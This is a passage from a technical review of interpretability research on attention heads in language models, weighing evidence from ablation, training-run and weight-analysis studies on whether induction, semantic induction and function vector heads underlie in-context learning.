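E is the embedding matrix. Each row of M ranks all possible next tokens by how strongly the head would promote them if it attended to that row's token. For the relation "country to capital", the head's score is the share of known pairs, such as France and Paris, in which the capital is among the top 10 entries in the country's row (the top 25 for Llama 3.1, which has a larger vocabulary). Elhelo and Geva counted a head as carrying the relation if it scored at least 15%, a threshold they chose partly by comparison with randomly initialised heads. The method uses no input text, so any relation it finds must be in the weights.

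They then removed the highest-scoring heads for a relation, up to 150 in Pythia 12B, and compared the result with two controls. In one, they removed randomly chosen heads. In the other, they removed the same heads but tested the model on different relations.

| Relation tested in Pythia 12B | Accuracy when intact | Random heads removed | Its own heads removed | Other relations, intact | Other relations, same heads removed |
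|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 95% | 0% | 89% | 90% |
| Country to language | 100% | 96% | 8% | 89% | 89% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 82% | 20% | 92% | 63% |
| Copying | 100% | 100% | 68% | 95% | 88% |

Removing the heads for capitals cut accuracy on capitals to zero without lowering accuracy on other relations. The heads for comparatives are less specific, since removing them also considerably lowered accuracy on other relations. The drops were often smaller in the Llama 3.1 models, but in 9 of 11 relations they still exceeded those in both controls. Ren and colleagues report no test of this kind. Using other relations as a control would show directly whether shared heads such as head 4 in layer 2 are specific to grammar.

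Elhelo and Geva also found heads whose weights map English words to French or Spanish ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the scores from the weights correlated with what the heads wrote on real prompts, at about 0.7 for French and 0.8 for Spanish. Some heads can apparently translate in their OV circuits, so a head that attends to "sleeps" could promote "dort" without leaving the translation to later layers. But the correlation doesn't show that the model relies on these heads when it translates.

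Their method's limitations partly complement those of the relation index. It ignores where a head attends, covers only relations between single tokens, and works poorly in early layers, where vectors may not yet correspond to output words. It could easily miss head 4 in layer 2.

### Heads that read the answer from the text

When the text contradicts what a model learned in training, the model's answer shows which source it used. In one example from *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025), a passage says Mike Tyson was a firefighter from 1980 to 1984, and the prompt then asks what he has worked as. The answer "firefighter" has to come from the passage, and "boxer" from the weights.

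They used a method that traces an answer's logit backwards through the network and assigns each head a share of the credit, called relevance. They scored each head as follows:

D = (average relevance when the answer comes from the passage) − (average relevance when there is no passage and the answer comes from memory)

The 100 heads with the highest scores are "in-context heads", and the 100 with the lowest are "parametric heads". In Llama 3.1 8B, removing 100 heads of the relevant kind cut the measure of correct answers by 44% to 69%, depending on the dataset and whether there was a passage. Removing parametric heads barely affected answers from passages and slightly improved them when the passage contradicted the stored fact.

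The reverse was less clean. Removing in-context heads also damaged answers from memory, probably because some of those heads read the question itself.

Kahardipraja and colleagues also took the outputs of 50 parametric heads from a statement about one person and inserted them into a question about another. Llama 3.1 then gave the first person's details 39% of the time, compared with 7% for random heads. This is direct evidence that these heads' outputs carry facts about a particular person. In Ren and colleagues' letter experiment, such heads would have no person or thing to retrieve facts about.

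In-context heads that copy a word from the passage are doing ordinary copying. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, looked for heads closer to Ren and colleagues' idea, which attend to one word and promote a different one that they read from the text. They measured how much each attended position k adds to the logit of the correct answer:

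contribution(k) = a(i, k) · x(k) · W_OV · w

Here w is the unembedding column for the answer. A head's score is the total contribution from the sentence that contains the answer, minus the contribution from an average stretch of the same length elsewhere in the text. The formula uses the vector at the attended position, so it avoids the ambiguity in Ren and colleagues' formula. The subtraction cancels any general preference for common words, so it would also solve the problem of heads that always promote "We".

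In one example from Gema and colleagues, a head in layer 16 of Qwen3-8B promotes "Yuki", a character in the text and the correct answer to the question. The head gives 8% of its attention to a token in "Kiasma", the name of a museum in Helsinki. The sentence containing "Kiasma" adds 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki", compared with 0.23 for a similar stretch of text elsewhere. The model can't know from training where this Yuki lives, so the name must come from the text. The head can read the name from the "Kiasma" token only if "Yuki" appears earlier in the text. A sentence like "Yuki lives next to Kiasma" would allow this, because earlier layers can carry the name forward to "Kiasma".

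A single answer can depend on both reading and recall. If the question asks who has been to Helsinki, the model has to use stored knowledge to connect Helsinki with Kiasma, and the text to connect Kiasma with Yuki. Stored knowledge then helps determine where the head attends, and the text determines what it writes.

Gema and colleagues tested the heads on 800 new questions, scoring each answer from 0 to 1 for overlap with the correct one. They disrupted the top 50 heads by replacing each head's query with its average, so their attention no longer depended on the question. The score for Qwen3-8B fell from 0.401 to zero. Disrupting 50 heads chosen by an older method, which looks for literal copying, lowered it only to 0.292, and disrupting random heads had little effect. Factual recall and simple arithmetic stayed near their normal levels.

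As a control, they also disrupted heads that push towards the right answer but draw mainly on other parts of the text. This had almost no effect.

Disrupting these heads also damaged literal copying in five of the six models tested, so they aren't specialised for indirect reading. Including what heads write in the score didn't always help. In Gemma 3 27B, a version based only on attention found more important heads. Still, these results are better evidence than the relation index that some heads attend to one word and supply another from the text, because the model's answers depend on those heads.

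### Do heads keep to one source?

Several comparisons suggest that models use partly different heads to recall stored knowledge and to read from the text. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) ranked function vector heads on tasks that require stored facts and on tasks that require understanding the prompt. All the models it tested except Mamba-1.4B used different heads for the two kinds of task. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) gave models a false capital for a country and tested whether individual heads promoted the capital in the prompt or the one the model had memorised.

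That second result may not generalise well. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), Li and others (2025) found that heads that favour the text and heads that favour memory can swap roles when the degree of conflict between the two sources changes slightly. Changing one head's output may therefore not reliably push a model towards either source. Kahardipraja and colleagues also note that some heads in the middle of their ranking don't clearly belong to either group. A head's label as a reader or a recaller may hold only for the kind of prompt on which researchers assigned it. Ren and colleagues tested their knowledge relations only on an unusual kind of prompt, abstracts in which letters replace names and many of the small words are missing.

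## Do these heads appear in training when in-context learning does?

Ren and colleagues argue that the heads they found with high relation indexes help to produce in-context learning, because the heads and the ability appear at about the same stage of training. Olsson and colleagues had made a similar argument about exact induction heads, which form in the same short window when their models get much better at using earlier text.

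InternLM2-1.8B was already trained, so Ren and colleagues trained a second model from scratch to see when the heads and in-context learning appeared. It had 20 layers of 16 heads and was trained on SlimPajama, a cleaned collection of 627 billion tokens of text. Each training step covered about 4 million tokens, and the full run of 40,000 steps covered about 164 billion. They saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights, every 200 steps, or about 800 million tokens, so the order of events between consecutive checkpoints is unknown.

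### Three levels of in-context learning

Chomsky proposed that people learning a language grasp its surface structure before its deep structure. Ren and colleagues expected something similar of language models and divided in-context learning into three levels of increasing difficulty:

1. **Loss reduction:** the model predicts later tokens in a text better than earlier ones.
2. **Format compliance:** the model answers in the same form as the examples in the prompt, even if the answer is wrong.
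3. **Pattern discovery:** the model finds the rule behind the examples and answers correctly.

For the first level, they compared the average loss on the first 50 tokens of a text with that on 50 later tokens, starting at about token 50 or token 450. Olsson and colleagues made a slightly different comparison, between the 50th and 500th tokens. The first 50 tokens include the opening words, which are hard to predict because almost nothing precedes them. The gap can therefore widen as the model learns to use the few words just before a token, even if it can't yet use distant ones.

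The other two levels use few-shot prompts with made-up tasks. In the simplest, the examples look like "apple, January: 0" and "April, orange: 1". The label is 0 if a fruit comes before a month and 1 if the month comes first. A harder version has a label for each of the four ordered combinations of fruits and months, and another has nine labels for combinations of fruits, animals and months. In a separate group of tasks, the model must answer "true" if two words are related, such as a verb and its object or a part and its whole. The "false" examples pair an animal with a month.

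The table shows when the abilities and the changes in the heads appeared.

| Step | Tokens seen | What the model could do | What changed in the heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 200 | Up to 0.8 billion | Loss gap already growing | Some relation indexes and copying scores start to rise |
| 400 | 1.6 billion | Begins to answer with a digit in the two-label tasks | |
| 600–800 | 2.5–3.3 billion | Does the same with four labels, then nine | |
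| 1,000 | 4.1 billion | Nearly always answers with a digit after 20 examples | Some copying scores start to fall |
| 1,000–2,000 | 4.1–8.2 billion | Begins to give correct labels | More relation indexes start to rise |
| 2,000 | 8.2 billion | Begins to answer "true" or "false", and to do so correctly | |
| 10,000 | 41 billion | Accuracy levels off | |

The levels appear in the expected order for the digit tasks. In the true-or-false tasks, which are closest to the relations that the heads are supposed to encode, the second and third levels can't be separated because the right format and the right answers both begin to appear at around step 2,000. Even at step 15,000, only about 50% to 70% of the answers have the right format, so the model's accuracy partly reflects whether it has learned to write "true" or "false".

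Guessing also makes it harder to date pattern discovery. A model that has learned to answer with one of the two digits in the prompt will be right about half the time without knowing the rule. Ren and colleagues reply that the model chooses among 92,544 tokens, not two. This is a fair point about the earliest checkpoints, but by step 1,000 the model almost always produced a digit after 20 examples. From then on, accuracy on a two-label task shows pattern discovery only if it is clearly above 50%. The date therefore depends on the accuracy threshold one chooses, and the paper gives about 4 billion tokens in one place and about step 1,400 (5.7 billion tokens) for the classification tasks in another.

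### From timing to a "crucial role"

Ren and colleagues computed each head's average relation index at successive training checkpoints. For grammatical relations, some indexes rise from the start of training, alongside loss reduction, while others rise only after 1,000 to 2,000 steps, alongside pattern discovery. They conclude that these heads have a "crucial role" in how models come to learn from context.

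Similarly, because some copying scores begin to rise at step 200, they infer that copying reduces the loss and produces format compliance. This makes sense for format, because a head that copies any digit that followed an earlier colon will produce an answer of the right form. They also suggest that some copying scores fall after step 1,000 because copying can cause wrong answers.

The match in timing is weak evidence, partly because loss reduction starts immediately, format compliance appears between steps 400 and 800, and pattern discovery appears between steps 1,000 and 2,000. A head whose relation index began to rise at any time in the first 2,000 steps would coincide with one of them.

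The rise of these heads may match the appearance of in-context learning less closely than the plots suggest. Ren and colleagues say they sampled heads with an increasing relation index for the plots, so the plotted scores were bound to rise. Judging the match would require knowing how many of the 320 heads' scores rose, how many fell, and whether the rises cluster around the training steps where the new abilities appear.

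Ren and colleagues also changed the score. Because few heads attend sharply to one token early in training, they dropped the 2.2 attention threshold and required only that the source receive the most attention. In InternLM2-1.8B, fewer than 5% of the cases that met this looser requirement passed the threshold. If the new model is similar, more than 95% of the cases behind the training curves would not have counted in the original analysis, and in many of them the rise in the target's logit could come from a token other than the source.

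The relation index also grows with the size of a head's output, so if that output slightly favours the target from the start, the curve could rise just because the output gets larger.

Even if these heads and in-context learning appeared at exactly the same time, that wouldn't show that one causes the other. In the first few thousand steps, the model learns common words, word order, grammar and exact copying, and many of its components change at once. Heads that promote a verb's object might help the model solve few-shot tasks, or the heads and the few-shot ability might both depend on better representations of words in earlier layers. One training run can't distinguish these explanations. Repeating it with a different random seed would show whether the two consistently appear together, but they would also do so if both depended on the same earlier development.

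### What the tasks need from the heads

It isn't obvious how a semantic induction head would help with "apple, January: 0". Such a head attends to one word and promotes a related word from the text, but the correct answer is a digit. A head that attends to an earlier line with the same combination of categories can copy that line's label, as Olsson and colleagues' pattern-matching head does in a very similar task. The right answer can therefore be a copied digit, which makes it less likely that copying scores fall because copying gives wrong answers.

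The true-or-false tasks seem a better fit, but the "false" examples make them easier than they sound. If every unrelated pair consists of an animal and a month, a model can answer "false" whenever a month appears and "true" otherwise, without checking whether "solve" and "problem" are a verb and its object. A semantic induction head might still help indirectly by adding information that later layers use, but Ren and colleagues don't trace any path from these heads to the answers.

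The finished InternLM2-1.8B has heads with high indexes for all ten relations, yet it can't fully master the classification tasks even with 100 examples in the prompt, though it does better on the true-or-false tasks. Semantic induction heads are therefore not enough for this kind of pattern discovery, but they could still be necessary. This is a different model from the one Ren and colleagues followed through training, so its results don't show how well the 20-layer model would have done.

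### How other kinds of head develop

Feucht and colleagues tracked token and concept copying scores through the training of OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. In OLMo-2-7b, some of the heads that became the strongest concept induction heads had high token copying scores earlier in training. This suggests that a head can learn to copy single tokens and later switch to whole words. The pattern is less clear in Pythia-6.9b, where removing token heads also damaged translation.

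The heads in these histories were also chosen for their final scores, so the rise in their concept scores is expected. Their high token scores earlier in training are more informative, because the selection didn't require them. This doesn't show that exact copying is a necessary first stage. Perhaps these heads copy whatever the attended position contains, and whole-word meanings become available only once earlier layers have learned to combine the pieces of a word.

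Function vector heads seem to develop in a similar way. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) followed seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 (about 2 billion tokens), and function vector heads appeared around step 16,000 (about 34 billion tokens). Many induction heads later became function vector heads, but none changed in the other direction. As such a head's function vector score rises, its induction score falls, which might also explain some of the drop in copying scores in Ren and colleagues' run.

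Few-shot accuracy in the Pythia models started to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, long before function vector heads did. But when Yin and Steinhardt removed heads from the finished models, they found that few-shot accuracy depended mainly on the function vector heads. Timing alone can therefore be misleading about which heads few-shot accuracy depends on. Alternatively, induction heads may support the first gains and function vector heads may take over later, as Yin and Steinhardt suspect.

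### What makes exact induction heads form

Researchers know much more about when exact induction heads form. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small models with different batch sizes (the number of sequences per step) and sequence lengths. They found that the following formula predicts the number of tokens a model has seen when its prefix matching scores begin to climb:

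N ≈ 574,000 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

B is the batch size and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. The number of parameters doesn't appear because it made no significant difference. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and the results barely changed across three random seeds.

Ren and colleagues' run used 4 million tokens per step. If each sequence has between 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, the formula predicts that exact induction heads start to form after 1.0 to 1.5 billion tokens, or around steps 260 to 360. The estimate is rough because the steps are about twice as large as any that Aoyama and colleagues tested, but it fits the early rise in copying scores and the first correctly formatted answers. Correct labels came hundreds of steps later.

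The formula also shows why token counts are a poor way to compare runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, places the window in Olsson and colleagues' models at about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Ren and colleagues' model began to find patterns at about 4 billion. These figures seem to match, but if the two studies used different batch sizes, the same token count could correspond to different stages of development.

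Whether induction heads form also depends on the training text. Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text in which they controlled how often a token [A] reappeared after an earlier pair [A][B], and how reliably [B] then followed. They trained 60 models on different combinations of these two values. Induction heads formed only when the two were high enough together, and reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. When [B] followed only 10% of the time, the heads never formed, however often [A] reappeared.

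In a further experiment, Aoyama and colleagues varied whether the vocabulary contained groups of words with similar patterns of following words. These groups made a difference only when repetition was barely sufficient for induction heads to form. They might encourage looser matching, but the scores measure only exact matching, so the experiment doesn't show whether word groups help fuzzy heads to develop.

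Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, mathematically analyzed how induction heads form in a simplified model with two attention layers. The model sees a list of labeled items and has to give the label of one of them. Its training can be described by changes in 19 numbers, and three of these are enough for an induction head. One sets how strongly each label attends to its item, another how strongly the query is matched with the right label, and the last how strongly the model outputs that label. Muşat and colleagues prove that the three numbers always grow in the same order, and that the time this takes increases with the square of the list's length.

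This appears to conflict with Aoyama and colleagues' finding that longer sequences produce induction heads after fewer steps, but the tasks differ. In the simplified task, a longer list adds wrong labels to search through, while the model still answers only one query. In ordinary text, a longer sequence also gives the model more predictions to learn from at each step and more repeated pairs.

None of this work explains when semantic induction heads form. Their formation might depend on how often related words occur together, which is a different property of the text from exact repetition.

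### Training without the pressure to copy

*Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that removing an induction head from a finished model can show that the model needs the head at that checkpoint, but not that the head's formation produced the ability. To test whether it did, researchers have to change the training.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained two models of 1 billion parameters, one normally and one, called Hapax, with some tokens left out of the loss. Whenever a pair of tokens had already appeared in the sequence, they left out the second token of the repeat. Hapax still read these tokens, but training did not reward it for predicting them. The excluded tokens made up 31.7% of all tokens.

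The change greatly reduced copying. At step 5,000, the normal model correctly continued repeated random sequences 93.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% for Hapax. A control model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens scored 93.5%, so learning from fewer tokens alone doesn't explain the difference. The normal model developed 12 heads with prefix matching scores above 0.8, while Hapax developed one.

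Şahin and colleagues then tested both models on 34 few-shot tasks where the answer usually isn't in the prompt, such as naming a country's capital. In some tasks the right answer did appear among the examples, so they also ran a version that left it out of them.

| Average accuracy after training | Normal model | Hapax |
|---|---|---|
| Original examples | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Examples that never contain the answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

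When the answer was excluded, the two models began to improve at similar points in training. This kind of few-shot learning therefore doesn't need many strong induction heads to appear suddenly, even though the two coincide in normal training.

The results also count against the idea that each of Ren and colleagues' levels builds on the one before. As Hapax trained, the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens got worse, yet few-shot accuracy held up. In the normal model, the sudden improvement in the drop in loss disappeared when Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that exact induction couldn't predict. This supports Ren and colleagues' view that copying drives much of loss reduction, but it also makes loss reduction look less like a foundation for pattern discovery.

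Hapax didn't remove copying entirely, and the main comparison uses one seed per model, though two further runs on a different computing setup showed similar trends. Both models also did poorly on the tasks most relevant here. With the answer excluded, they translated 4.3% and 6.1% of words correctly on average and found the right synonym about 2% of the time. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence about few-shot learning in general than about translation or synonyms.

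Concept induction heads and function vector heads still developed in Hapax, so neither seems to need strong pressure to copy exact tokens. This makes it less likely that concept heads must begin as fully developed token heads, which one might infer from the OLMo-2-7b histories. Şahin and colleagues didn't measure relation indexes, so the experiment doesn't test whether semantic induction heads play the role Ren and colleagues attributed to them.

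## Does in-context learning depend on these heads?

How much in-context learning depends on induction heads varies with the task. When the answer is a label that already appears in the prompt, removing exact induction heads greatly reduces performance, even in large models. When the model has to produce an answer that isn't in the prompt, exact induction heads seem to matter much less than function vector heads. Researchers have hardly tested whether in-context learning depends on semantic induction heads, as Ren and colleagues define them.

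### The 2022 hypothesis

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, including ones that match loosely, account for "the actual majority" of in-context learning in large models, which they measured as the fall in loss along a text. They called their evidence preliminary and indirect, and rated it as follows:

| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with feed-forward blocks | Large models |
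|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For large models, the main evidence is that in-context learning improves abruptly at about the time induction heads form. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models at many points in training. In models with more than one layer, the gap between the loss at the 50th token and the loss at the 500th grew abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, the unit of loss with natural logarithms. A gap of 0.4 means that the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position, as a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same window, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and the training loss showed a visible bump. Olsson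 and colleagues call this a phase change, and more than 75% of the final gap appeared during it.

The researchers noted that they had only about 15 snapshots of each large model, so a coincidence in timing is less surprising there. They also noted that the phase change might be the point at which a model learns to combine layers in general, which would allow induction heads and other useful circuits to form together.

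The gap also ended up at about 0.4 nats in models of very different sizes. Larger models are generally better at few-shot tasks, so the gap can't measure everything people usually mean by in-context learning.

To go beyond timing, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. An induction head normally needs an earlier head to tell each position what came before it. They gave each head a trainable number α and mixed each position's key with the previous position's key:

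new key(j) = σ(α) · key(j) + (1 − σ(α)) · key(j − 1)

One experiment changed attention heads so that they could match on the previous token without help from another layer. One-layer models, which normally show little in-context learning, then developed it, and deeper models developed it earlier. This is good evidence that induction is enough to produce a large loss gap. It is weaker evidence about large models, which have room for many other circuits.

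The most direct evidence came from removing heads. In small models without feed-forward blocks, almost all of the loss gap seemed to come from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues considered the result only suggestive for small models with feed-forward blocks, where in-context learning could also come from interactions between attention and feed-forward blocks. They didn't remove heads from their full-scale models. Their evidence there was timing and a few striking examples, such as the translation head, and they rated the examples as evidence of plausibility.

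### Removing induction heads from larger models

Bansal and colleagues' study of OPT-66B came closer to a test at scale. They could remove up to 70% of the model's attention heads, or 20% of its feed-forward layers, with little loss of accuracy. Largely the same heads were important across tasks and numbers of examples, and these partly overlapped with the heads that scored high on prefix matching. But the researchers removed the least important heads first, so they didn't measure what induction heads contribute as a group.

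Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova tested this in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, using Llama-3-8B (1,024 attention heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304). They ranked the heads by prefix matching on random tokens and removed the top 1% or 3%, replacing each head's output with its average over ordinary English sentences. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

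The main tasks use patterns that are unlikely to have appeared in training. In one, the prompt labels strings of letters "Foo" if they repeat, like "X H X H", and "Bar" if they are random. In another, "Foo" marks a fruit followed by an animal, and "Bar" marks a piece of furniture followed by a profession. The table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy in percent. Guessing would score 50% on the first three rows and 25% on the last.

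| Task | Examples in prompt | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating letters | 10 | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Word pairs, two labels | 5 | 83.1 | 72.1 | 82.1 | 51.6 | 78.8 |
| Word pairs, two labels | 10 | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Word pairs, four labels | 20 | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |

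The drop of "up to ~32%" in Crosbie and Shutova's abstract is the 31.6-percentage-point fall in the first row, from removing about ten heads. Removing about 31 heads lowers accuracy by up to 39.8 points. The effects in InternLM2-20B followed the same pattern but were mostly smaller. With four labels, removing the top 3% of heads lowered its accuracy from 77.3% to 41.3%, while removing random heads lowered it to 73.1%.

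They also used seven ordinary language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, and measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. In Llama-3-8B, removing the top 1% cut this benefit by 63.8% on a task about whether sentences are subjective, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On one sentiment task, the benefit fell by 113%, so the altered model did worse with ten examples than with none. Percentages like these can exaggerate the damage, since losing a few points of accuracy can erase a small benefit. On the hate speech task, however, targeted removal did no more damage than random removal.

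When Crosbie and Shutova replaced meaningful labels such as "Yes" and "No" with "Foo" and "Bar", removing 1% of the heads lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy by around 20% on the three tasks it could still do. The new labels carry no hint of the answer, so the model has to learn their meaning from the examples.

### What supports the word "fuzzy"

Crosbie and Shutova conclude that these heads use a "fuzzy" version of prefix matching and copying. Three parts of their work support this conclusion to different degrees.

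The design of the two-label word tasks provides the best support. If the new pair was "mango shark", the examples never included "mango monkey", so the model couldn't find the label by looking for another line with "mango". A head that matched only the colon would promote "Foo" and "Bar" about equally, because every earlier label follows a colon. The heads also couldn't improve the score just by making the model answer in the right format, because the scoring compares only the probabilities of the permitted labels. To choose the right label, some part of the model has to recognise that "mango shark" resembles an example such as "grape panda".

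The heads that score high on exact matching are therefore needed for a task that exact matching can't solve. This doesn't establish that they do the loose matching themselves, because a head can behave differently on random tokens and on word lists, and removing it removes both behaviors.

The second piece of evidence comes from attention patterns. Crosbie and Shutova examined the five heads in Llama-3-8B with the highest prefix matching scores. At the final colon, one head in layer 15 attended mostly to earlier labels, especially the correct one. At the end of "grape", it attended to the words that had followed other fruits. These patterns fit fuzzy matching, but they come from a handful of heads on selected prompts, and Crosbie and Shutova note that the preference for the correct label wasn't consistent across heads.

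Third, they left the heads in place and blocked part of their attention. In the word tasks, they stopped each token from attending to any token that had followed an earlier member of its own category. The categories included fruits, labels, colons and line breaks. Blocking this attention in the top 3% of Llama-3-8B's heads lowered accuracy on the four-label task from 78.3% to 45.2%, nearly as much as removing the heads did. In InternLM2-20B, blocking usually lowered accuracy more than removal did. This is probably because a blocked head has to spread its attention over the wrong tokens and writes misleading information, whereas removal replaces the head's output with an average, which is fairly neutral.

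Blocking shows that the heads work by reading what followed earlier matches, but it doesn't separate exact matches from fuzzy ones. At the final colon, the blocked tokens include all the earlier labels, which an exact match on the colon would also find. In the letter tasks, Crosbie and Shutova blocked only the tokens after labels, colons and line breaks, and accuracy still fell almost as much as when they removed the heads.

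A sharper test would force each head to spread its attention to labels equally across all earlier labels. The head could still match colons exactly but could no longer favour lines that resemble the new one. If accuracy fell as much as it does when the heads are removed entirely, their contribution would have to come from the fuzzy matching between lines.

### Function vector heads

Crosbie and Shutova didn't check whether the heads they removed also did something else. Yin and Steinhardt did, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, which they found in three steps:

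1. They averaged a head's output over good prompts for a task, each with ten solved examples.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task.
3. They inserted the head's average output into the shuffled prompt and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

The average contains nothing specific to the new question, so a head that helps in step 3 must provide information about which task to do. Yin and Steinhardt used 26 tasks to find these heads and 19 other tasks to test what happened without them.

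The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score hardly overlap. The two groups have no heads in common in seven of the 12 models, and the overlap is 5–15% in the other five. But function vector heads typically rank around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score, and induction heads rank similarly high by function vector score. Choosing heads by induction score therefore tends to include heads that also signal the task.

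Yin and Steinhardt first removed the top heads of each kind without allowing for overlap between induction heads and function vector heads. As Crosbie and Shutova's results would suggest, removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads. Removing function vector heads hurt it even more. Yin and Steinhardt then removed induction heads again but kept the top 2% of function vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, accuracy fell about as much as it did when they removed random heads. Removing function vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still seriously reduced accuracy.

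The difference between the two groups grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two groups mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy. This is one reason the results Olsson and colleagues got by removing heads from small models may not hold for larger ones.

The comparison is somewhat uneven, though. The function vector score measures how much a head helps the model answer few-shot prompts correctly, while the induction score measures where a head attends on random tokens. This gives function vector heads an advantage when the two groups are compared on few-shot answers, even on new tasks. A fairer comparison would also choose the induction heads by their effects, as Feucht and colleagues did in their tests on vocabulary lists.

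The induction score also covers only exact matches, while the 2022 hypothesis was about fuzzy ones. A head that matches loosely and ignores random tokens wouldn't count as an induction head here, and it could be one of the function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt consider the related idea that function vector heads combine induction with another mechanism, but they object that removing function vector heads with low induction scores still does a lot of damage to in-context learning. That argument counts against exact induction as an ingredient, but it leaves open whether function vector heads use loose matching to work out the task.

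### When the answer isn't in the prompt

Şahin and colleagues' Hapax model, trained without reward for continuing repeated pairs of tokens, also learned few-shot tasks about as well as a normal model. Results on individual tasks show more about when copying matters:

| Task | Normal model | Hapax | Normal model, answer kept out of examples | Hapax, answer kept out of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
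| Pick the first of three listed words | 94.9% | 19.1% | not applicable | not applicable |
| Judge sentiment | 64.6% | 17.4% | 2.7% | 36.8% |
| Country to capital | 29.6% | 42.3% | 30.7% | 42.3% |
| Present to past tense | 55.3% | 78.2% | 55.3% | 78.2% |
| French to English | 11.0% | 11.9% | 11.0% | 11.9% |

Hapax does very poorly at picking a word from a list, where the answer has to be copied. It does better than the normal model on tense and capitals, where the model has to produce a new word.

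The sentiment results are harder to interpret. There are only a few possible labels, and the examples leave out the right one for the new sentence, so a model that tends to reuse labels will nearly always fail. Hapax has the opposite tendency, because continuing an earlier pair was the wrong prediction at every position that counted in its training. Şahin and colleagues found signs that it had learned to avoid repetition. Its accuracy at continuing repeated natural text fell over training, and six of its ten best prefix-matching heads lowered the score of the token they should have copied, compared with two in the normal model.

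This tendency may also help Hapax on capitals, because every capital in the examples is wrong for the new country. So the safer conclusion is that few-shot learning of new answers still works without strong induction heads, since the results don't show that it works better without them. Function vector heads still mattered for these tasks in Hapax, which fits Yin and Steinhardt's result.

A stricter version of Hapax comes closer to testing fuzzy induction. Şahin and colleagues left token B out of the loss whenever the pair [A][B] resembled an earlier pair [A*][B*], with a cosine similarity above 0.3 between the input embeddings of A and A* and between those of B and B*. This removed 52.5% of the tokens from the loss, far more than ordinary Hapax did.

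When the examples didn't contain the answer, the stricter model averaged 12.8% over the 34 tasks, against 15.1% for the normal model. It did worse on tense changes and plurals, but better on translation into English (7.9% against 4.3%) and antonyms (6.9% against 0.6%). The translation result doesn't show that translation needs no training pressure towards fuzzy copying, because similarity between input embeddings mostly catches cases such as "National" with and without a space in front. A fuzzy head can compare vectors from earlier layers, in which a word and its translation may be much closer. Losing half of the training signal also has its own effects, and Şahin and colleagues have no control that leaves out as many random tokens.

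### Why the results seem to conflict

Part of the disagreement is about what in-context learning means. Yin and Steinhardt measured few-shot accuracy and the loss gap between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the loss gap more than removing function vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. Removing function vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more. In Şahin and colleagues' experiment, the normal model's loss on held-out text was 2.67 at step 5,000, and Hapax's was 3.76. A model that ignored the same number of random tokens reached 2.70, so the large difference comes from copying. Induction heads therefore still look important for the quantity Olsson and colleagues measured. The later results are stronger evidence against the common reading of their paper, that induction heads explain few-shot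 learning.

The studies also used different tasks, which probably explains most of the contrast between Crosbie and Shutova's results and those from Hapax. In every task that Crosbie and Shutova used, the answer is one of a few labels, and the prompt normally contains it. Saanum and colleagues used sequences of random tokens, which a model can predict only by copying. Yin and Steinhardt's main results average over 19 varied tasks, which could hide a large effect on a few tasks that need copying.

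A recent experiment also suggests that copying helps in-context learning. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) added a mechanism to the output layer that can point to an earlier position and raise the probability of the token there. The model mixes this with its usual prediction. In base models with 1.7 billion parameters, scores on the few-shot tasks of LongBench, a benchmark of long prompts, rose from 20.7 to 28.3 with ordinary attention, and from 16.6 to 30.3 when each attention head could attend only to the last 256 tokens. The models also relied on fewer induction heads, which suggests that the new mechanism took over part of their work. But the models also became better at predicting tokens they didn't copy, so better copying may not fully explain the higher few-shot scores.

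The most likely reason Crosbie and Shutova disagree with Yin and Steinhardt is that some heads are both induction heads and function vector heads. The top 3% of heads by prefix matching in Llama-3-8B could easily include some strong function vector heads. The blocking experiment doesn't rule this out, because a head that works out the task from the examples also has to read their labels, which blocking prevented. Yin and Steinhardt didn't test Llama-3-8B or InternLM2-20B. Repeating the removal on these models while keeping the function vector heads would show how much of the drop in performance remains.

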